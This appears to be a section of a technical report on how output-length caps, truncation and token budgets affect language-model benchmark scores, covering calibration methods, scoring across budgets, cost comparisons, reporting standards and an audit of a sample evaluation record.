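At 4 bytes per token, a cap of 4,096 tokens allows 16,384 bytes, or about 16,384 characters of plain English. A model that averages 3 bytes per token needs about 5,461 tokens for the same text, so the cap would cut the text off three-quarters of the way through.

Aleph Alpha's evaluation software can correct for this by scaling the cap and rounding up:

scaled cap = cap × 4.0 / (bytes per token)

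A cap of 100 tokens becomes 200 for a model with 2 bytes per token and 50 for one with 8. If the user hasn't measured a model's bytes per token and supplies no value, the software assumes 4.0, a rule of thumb from OpenAI, and leaves the cap unchanged.

One conversion factor per model may not be enough, because the differences between tokenizers depend on the text. Going by the measurements of Roberts, Han and Albanie, text that takes 4,096 tokens with the most compact tokenizer could take 6,144 with the least compact one if it is prose of some kinds, but 8,192 if it is strings of digits. A factor measured on news articles could be quite wrong for arithmetic. It would be better to divide bytes by tokens in the model's own responses to some trial questions.

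Bytes are also a poor measure of text length across languages. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three, though the character often carries more meaning than a letter.

Scaling the cap also does not solve the larger problem, since models differ far more in how much they write than in how they divide text into tokens. A model that gets 5,462 tokens instead of 4,096 can take a third more generation steps, so allowing models the same amount of text can let some use more computation. An evaluator who cares about how much computation models use has reason to leave the cap unscaled.

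### Raising the cap until the score settles

If the aim is to measure ability given ample room, the most direct approach is to find out how much room each model needs. Verma recommends a calibration along these lines:

1. Set aside some questions that will not count towards the final score. They should resemble the real test in difficulty, since harder problems usually need longer responses.
2. Run each model on them with a range of caps.
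3. At each cap, record the accuracy, the truncation rate, the lengths of the responses and the stop reasons.
4. Choose the smallest cap whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the plateau and whose truncation rate is acceptably low.
5. Confirm the choice on different questions, and repeat the process if the model, prompt, task or reasoning mode changes.

The table shows how this might look for two invented models on 200 calibration questions.

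| Cap | Model A correct | A truncated | Model B correct | B truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 76.0% | 3.0% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| 4,096 | 78.0% | 0.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% |
| 8,192 | 78.0% | 0.5% | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| 16,384 | 78.0% | 0.5% | 82.0% | 2.0% |
| 32,768 | 78.5% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 1.5% |

With a tolerance of one point, A needs 4,096 tokens and B needs 16,384. With a tolerance of three points, A needs only 2,048. The tolerance also affects the limit in real data. Verma's second GSM8K sweep gives a limit of 512 tokens with a two-point tolerance and 1,024 with a one-point tolerance. Evaluators should therefore choose the tolerance before seeing the results.

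The evaluator can avoid giving B four times as many tokens as A by capping both models at 16,384. A's score barely changes above 4,096, so the shared cap is high enough for both. This works only if every model's context window and maximum output length are large enough. A higher cap adds little computation when most responses finish well before it, but a few that never stop on their own can still add a lot.

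The evaluator can usually run each model once at the highest cap, then shorten the saved responses to each lower cap, instead of running the model five times. This would not work for FrontierMath, because its prompt states the limit and the model may adjust its response to fit.

Testing the cap on new questions guards against choosing one that looked sufficient by luck. If none of 200 new responses is truncated, the true truncation rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If accuracy is outside the tolerance, the evaluator can try the next higher cap and check again.

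The two conditions in the fourth step can conflict. If a model is prone to endless responses, as the one that Nohara and colleagues re-tested probably was, an evaluator who insisted on near-zero truncation would keep raising the cap without benefit. It makes more sense to stop raising it once accuracy is flat and the responses still being truncated are clearly loops.

Sometimes the score is still rising at the highest cap the evaluator can afford. McFadyen and colleagues judge this from the last doubling of the budget:

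growth = [score(cap) − score(cap / 2)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as flat when its growth is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million.

The rule is very strict for a small benchmark. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 attempts, five on each of 12 problems. If one attempt first succeeds during the last doubling, the score rises by 1.7 points and the curve no longer counts as flat. When the tolerance is smaller than the value of one answer, the result depends mostly on luck.

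### Scores at several caps

An evaluator who reports scores at several token caps doesn't have to decide which cap is right, and readers can look up the score at the cap they care about. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this for evaluations that inform safety or policy decisions. Scores at both low and high caps matter because a well-funded attacker might use far more tokens than an ordinary user.

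The researchers use one set of long attempts to plot score against token budget. For each attempt, they note how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted its best answer. On a benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring, the score at a budget of t tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded within t tokens. The curve never falls, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one. This method suits settings where a correct answer can be recognised, for example by running a program's tests. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores on most benchmarks were lower.

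A curve also shows the effect of varying only one limit. Each model call in this study had a separate limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, and the software summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. Changing either setting could change the curves.

The main drawback of reporting several scores is that they may not give a ranking. If two curves cross, neither model is better at every budget. One solution is to average the scores over a range of budgets, as *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did for OverthinkingBench, a set of easy questions meant to reveal models that reason longer than they need to.

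For a budget of t, they count the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t thinking tokens, meaning tokens explicitly marked as reasoning. They then average this share over all budgets from 0 to 1,000, which gives the area under the curve. The sum can be done one response at a time. A wrong answer contributes nothing, and a correct answer with k thinking tokens contributes:

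max(0, 1 − k / 1,000)

A correct answer without thinking is worth 1, one with 250 thinking tokens is worth 0.75, and one with 1,200 is worth 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean thinking tokens | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 |
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 |

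Thinking raises Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowers its area score by 79.5. The area score also reflects how response lengths are distributed, which the mean length does not. If every Claude Sonnet 4 response had used 706 thinking tokens, the model's area score would have been about 29. It was actually 71.3 because most responses were much shorter and a few were very long.

The size of the penalty depends largely on the 1,000-token ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, Qwen3-8B with thinking would score roughly 82, assuming its correct responses were of average length and few exceeded the ceiling. It would still trail the version without thinking, but by about 13 points. The metric also doesn't count reasoning in ordinary output, so a model labelled non-thinking can write at length without being penalized.

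On hard problems, Aggarwal and colleagues measure plain accuracy with no limit on thinking instead of using the area score. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these problems improves from 14.0% to 47.7% when thinking is on. They then combine this accuracy with the area score on easy questions, using a formula that stays close to the lower of the two, so a model needs to be brief on easy questions and accurate on hard ones to score well.

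### Equal cost or equal time

Customers spend money and wait for output, and one model's tokens can cost many times as much as another's. Comparing models by cost also removes the tokenizer problem, because the cost includes any extra tokens a model needs for the same text.

Artificial Analysis does not cap spending, but it reports how much it costs to run its index on each model, based mainly on the providers' own token counts, so readers can compare models that cost about the same. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes one of its charts, on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at roughly $0.028 per task. Several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much.

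A cost comparison can quickly go out of date, because a provider can change its prices without changing the model. Cost also depends on how often each model gets the discount for reusing stored parts of a prompt. Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of this rate, so the cost it calculates for the same run can also change from month to month.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues' five-minute time limit makes sense for everyday tasks, but a model could pass or fail it depending on how busy the provider was. Time limits are also hard to compare with limits on tokens or turns. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate from their own runs that a published limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench equals about 7.3 million tokens, and that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro equal about 16 million. The lowest published limit they found for SWE-Bench Pro came to 473,000 tokens, about 1/34 of the highest.

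A comparison at equal token budgets should also specify how the tokens are divided among attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total tokens across ten separate attempts instead of using them all on one, and counted a success if any attempt was right, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. The ten-attempt scores are relevant only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is right.

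### Matching the limit to the question

The two invented models show how much the choice of limit matters. Their scores at 32,768 tokens are the right ones for comparing what they can do with ample room, and B leads 82.5% to 78.5%. Running each model at its own maximum limit would give the same result, as long as each limit was above the point where that model's score levels off.

For a product that allows 2,048 tokens, the relevant scores are those at that limit, where A leads by 76% to 41%. Calibration would be a mistake because it would remove the limit that users will face. The test should also copy the product's context window, time limit and reasoning effort. If the product's prompt includes the length limit, the test prompt should too.

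A comparison of efficiency depends on token prices as well as lengths. Suppose B's tokens cost a quarter as much as A's. With A capped at 2,048 tokens and B at 8,192, the maximum cost per response would be the same, and the scores would be nearly equal, at 76% for A and 77% for B. If B's price doubled, its cap would have to fall to 4,096 tokens to keep the maximum cost equal, and A would lead by 76% to 63%.

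## What to report about length settings

The ranking of the two invented models in the previous section depended on the cap, so readers need to know the cap to use either score. But the cap alone does not show how many of each model's responses it cut off.

Verma recommends reporting four length fields beside every accuracy result: the configured cap, the distribution of response lengths (preferably the median and some high percentiles), the share of responses that reached the cap, and the engine's stopping conditions. For models that reason before answering, the record should also separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens where the format allows it. These fields belong in what Verma calls a run record, which describes the conditions that produced a result. It also includes the exact model version, the engine and its version, numerical precision, hardware, decoding settings, and the prompt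 and scoring method.

The four fields would expose most cut-off responses, but not a shortened prompt. A fuller list has nine items.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Output cap, and which tokens it counts | It sets the most room any response could have; some budgets also count prompts and tool results |
| Context window as served | The evaluator may run a model with a smaller window than it supports |
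| Actual lengths: median and high percentiles | If the 90th percentile equals the cap, at least a tenth of responses used all their room |
| Truncation rate for each model | One pooled rate can hide a large difference between models |
| Stop conditions, including time and turn limits | A stop string can end a response early without adding to the truncation rate |
| Rule for scoring truncated responses | The same unfinished text can earn a point or a zero |
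| Prompt-truncation rule, and how many prompts it affected | Stop reasons do not reveal a shortened prompt |
| Reasoning setting | Higher effort usually means longer responses and so more truncation |
| Reasoning and answer tokens, counted separately | They help show whether the model ran out of room before it began to answer |

The second item needs careful wording because a "32K context" could mean the prompt, the prompt and response so far, or the prompt plus the space reserved for a response. Verma's book specifies the meaning each time. When a second model grades the answers, its limits matter too. OpenAI's model graders, for example, have their own settings for token cap and reasoning effort.

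### What a shared format can store

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format and public database for evaluation results, which are otherwise spread across incompatible logs, papers and leaderboards. Each run has a file that records who ran it and lists the model, harness, settings and scores. An optional second file has a line for each question, with the prompt, the response and its score. Converters translate logs from three harnesses (Stanford's HELM, LM Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI) into this format.

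The database keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark in HELM and 48.8 in LM Evaluation Harness. Both records are valid, and each includes the name of its harness.

The next table checks the nine items against the published description of version 0.2.2.

| Item | Where it goes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Generation settings | Optional |
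| Context window as served | Free-form details | No field of its own |
| Actual lengths | Token counts for each question | Optional; the reader must work out the percentiles |
| Truncation rate | – | No field |
| Stop conditions | Generation settings | Optional |
| Rule for scoring truncated responses | – | No field, though each question's entry gives the extraction method |
| Prompt-truncation rule | – | No field |
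| Reasoning setting | A flag for whether the model reasoned | Optional; effort level only in free-form details |
| Separate reasoning tokens | Token counts for each question | Optional |

A reader can calculate the truncation rate from the second file for some harnesses. The Inspect AI converter keeps each response's stop reason and token counts. The HELM converter keeps token counts, but its description doesn't mention stop reasons. The description of the LM Evaluation Harness converter mentions neither, so a reader would have to count tokens in the saved text. That converter also enters a zero and marks the answer wrong when the log has no numeric score for a question, so a missing result could look like a wrong answer.

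Runs at different caps are also hard to tell apart by name. The recommended identifier consists of the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time, so the identifiers for runs at 2,048 and 32,768 tokens would differ only in creation time. Contributors raised this problem in a 2026 review of the format, and one replied that they had no good readable way to identify runs with slightly different parameters, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*.

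Batzner and colleagues made most fields optional because a stricter format would have excluded many existing results. Their database is therefore large but has many blanks. Only 23% of entries, averaged over its 31 source formats, include the maximum number of tokens.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a reporting tool on the same database and found the cap missing from 95.6% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. This figure is worse mainly because it counts every combination once, while the 23% gives a small, well-documented source as much weight as a huge one. One source, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the runs in the database. For benchmarks that test agents, every combination lacked the evaluation limits.

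For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. A blank doesn't prove that a developer withheld the cap, because many entries come from papers and leaderboards, and the import may have missed a number in the original document.

More than one organization had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Length limits may explain some of those differences, but nobody can work out how many unless the organizations report the limits they used.

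### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft includes cost control among its principles because higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. That is a reason to report the effort setting and the tokens used. The draft also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, which are useful but would not show that a length cap had lowered a score.

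*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It is nonbinding guidance for outside evaluators, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score every model's outputs in the same way, but they may generate those outputs under different settings if they want each model's best performance. By that reasoning, two models could have different caps and effort levels, but evaluators should score truncated responses the same way for both.

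Under the guidance, evaluators who adjust their method between runs should also document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An evaluator who doubled the cap after seeing many truncated responses would therefore report both runs. According to the guidance, it is still an open research question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an obligation. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The guidance's summary of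 the requirement doesn't mention length settings, but reproducing a score seems to require knowing the output cap, so a signatory would at least have to record it.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the shared database, makes the most specific request. Its *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* asks developers to disclose their reasoning budget, output length, context handling, decoding settings, harness version, test set and number of attempts. This list covers more of the nine items than the official guidance does, but it omits the truncation rate, and "output length" could mean either the cap or the actual length of responses. Compliance is voluntary here too, and the coalition's tool shows gaps in reporting but doesn't grade anyone.

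Voluntary guidance can gain some force if buyers or insurers start to expect it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance.

### Auditing a sample report

NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* advises users of its evaluation software to raise the output cap significantly for reasoning models. It also advises them to look up the developer's recommended settings in the model card and check in the logs that the reasoning finished. The worked example allows 32,768 tokens with reasoning on and 1,024 for a simpler test with reasoning off. NVIDIA also wants model cards to include recommended generation settings, but its table of such settings for four model families covers only sampling, not length.

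The software can write a file of reasoning statistics. NVIDIA's published sample covers 3,672 responses, of which 2,860 contained reasoning. The reasoning finished in all of those, and NVIDIA concludes that the cap was high enough.

The sample covers two of the nine items well. It counts reasoning and answers separately, though in words because the service returned no token counts, and it reports how many responses ended before the reasoning was complete. It gives mean and maximum lengths but no median or percentiles. The cap and the reasoning setting appear in the example's configuration file instead of the statistics file, so a reader needs both. Neither file gives the context window, the stop strings, the rule for scoring truncated responses or the prompt-truncation rule.

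The mean of 153 reasoning words appears to include the 812 responses with no reasoning. Dividing the total by only the 2,860 responses with reasoning gives a mean of 196. The count of unfinished reasoning leaves out responses that finished their reasoning but were cut off partway through the answer.

The 812 responses are also worth checking, because one of the formats the software recognizes marks only the end of the reasoning. If a response in that format hit the cap while still reasoning, it would contain no marker, and the software might count it as not having reasoned at all. That probably didn't happen here, because the longest response was 863 words, far short of the example's cap of 32,768 tokens, assuming the run used that cap. NVIDIA's conclusion is therefore probably right, but the maximum length is better evidence for it than the finished count.

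### An example record

The record below is an invented example in which two models answered the same 2,000 questions about technical documents. Both runs used the same engine version, numerical precision and answer extractor. Lengths are in tokens.

| | Model P (invented) | Model Q (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Output cap, reasoning and answer together | 16,384 | 16,384 |
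| Context window supported | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Context window as served | 131,072 | 32,768 |
| Response length, median | 2,100 | 6,200 |
| Response length, 90th percentile | 5,800 | 16,384 |
| Mean reasoning tokens | 2,540 | 7,080 |
| Mean answer tokens | 360 | 320 |
| Truncated responses | 20 (1%) | 240 (12%) |
| Truncated before the answer began | 12 | 208 |
| Truncated while repeating the same text | 16 | 22 |
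| Stop conditions | Model finishes or hits the cap | Model finishes or hits the cap |
| Score for a truncated response | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt rule | Reserve the full cap, then cut the middle of the prompt if needed | Reserve the full cap, then cut the middle of the prompt if needed |
| Prompts shortened | 0 | 160 (8%) |
| Correct on those 160 questions | 104 | 48 |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | High |

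P leads by 4 points, or 80 questions. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. From the scores alone, P looks like the better model.

The record makes that much less certain. On the 160 questions where Q received a shortened document, P got 56 more right, which accounts for most of its lead. On the other 1,840, P scored 74.8% and Q scored 73.5%, a gap that could easily be chance. Q may be worse at long documents, and we can't tell that apart from the effect of the missing text using the record alone. But Q supports a window four times as large as the one it was given, so the evaluator could find out by rerunning those 160 questions with the larger window.

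Q also hit the length cap far more often than P. Only 22 of Q's 240 truncated responses were stuck in a loop, so many of the other 218 might have finished with a higher cap. If 85 of those had been correct, Q would have outscored P even if all four of P's non-looping truncated responses had also been correct. A more lenient scoring rule would probably help Q less, since 208 of its 240 truncated responses were cut off before the answer began.

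Under exactly these settings, P is still the better choice because it scored higher and used about 2,900 tokens per question, compared with Q's 7,400. It would take another run to find out whether Q would do as well at medium effort, with fewer tokens and less truncation.

### The cost of keeping a record

Seven of the 17 rows in that table are settings or limits, which an evaluator knows before the run and can copy once. The other ten come from the scores and the logs. Including a token count and a stop reason for each response would add 2,000 short lines per model. Even the full text is manageable, since Q's 14.8 million output tokens come to about 59 megabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

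Publishing the text of responses could also leak a private test into the training data of later models, because responses often repeat parts of the question. Token counts and stop reasons carry little of that risk, so an evaluator can publish them even when the questions must stay secret.

The larger burden is probably the time people spend writing the record. Reuel and colleagues note that filling in forms by hand duplicates work for evaluators, and that few people have adopted such documentation. A harness that wrote the record automatically would avoid most of that work.

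Leaving out lengths also makes it hard to estimate the cost of repeating an evaluation. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate for repeating every evaluation in their database was about $221,000. They assumed 1,000 questions per evaluation and 20 output tokens per question, which is enough for a short label but not a worked solution. With 1,000 output tokens per question and the rest of their formula unchanged, the estimate would be about $5.6 million.

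### When the provider hides the reasoning

An outsider who runs a model through a commercial service can still recover part of the record, because the service normally returns a count of output tokens, which often includes the hidden reasoning. Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)*, the documentation for software that relays requests to AI providers, defines its output count to include this reasoning. It also includes a warning that Envoy does not verify the figures, which come from the providers.

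If the service doesn't report reasoning tokens separately, evaluators can estimate them by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from the total output tokens. For example, a response with 2,048 output tokens and a 148-token visible answer used about 1,900 tokens for reasoning. An accurate estimate requires counting the visible text with the model's own tokenizer or a close substitute.

The usage data a service returns can depend on which interface the evaluator uses. NVIDIA's *vendor usage field reference* lists a reasoning-token field and a cost field that xAI supplies through one of its interfaces but not the other. IBM's watsonx returns a stop reason alongside its token counts. Before starting a long run, an evaluator should check that the chosen interface supplies the fields they plan to report.

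Readers can recover much less from a published score. If the report gives the amount spent on output, they can divide it by the price per token to get the total output. A 1,000-question run that spent $150 on output at $15 per million tokens produced 10 million tokens, or an average of 10,000 per question. That average could come from responses of similar length or from many shorter ones and a few that reached the cap.

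Token counts also can't show whether hidden reasoning was close to an answer or stuck in a loop. An outsider with access to the model can rerun the questions whose responses were truncated, using a higher cap. But if most responses reach that cap too, only someone who can read the reasoning could tell the difference.
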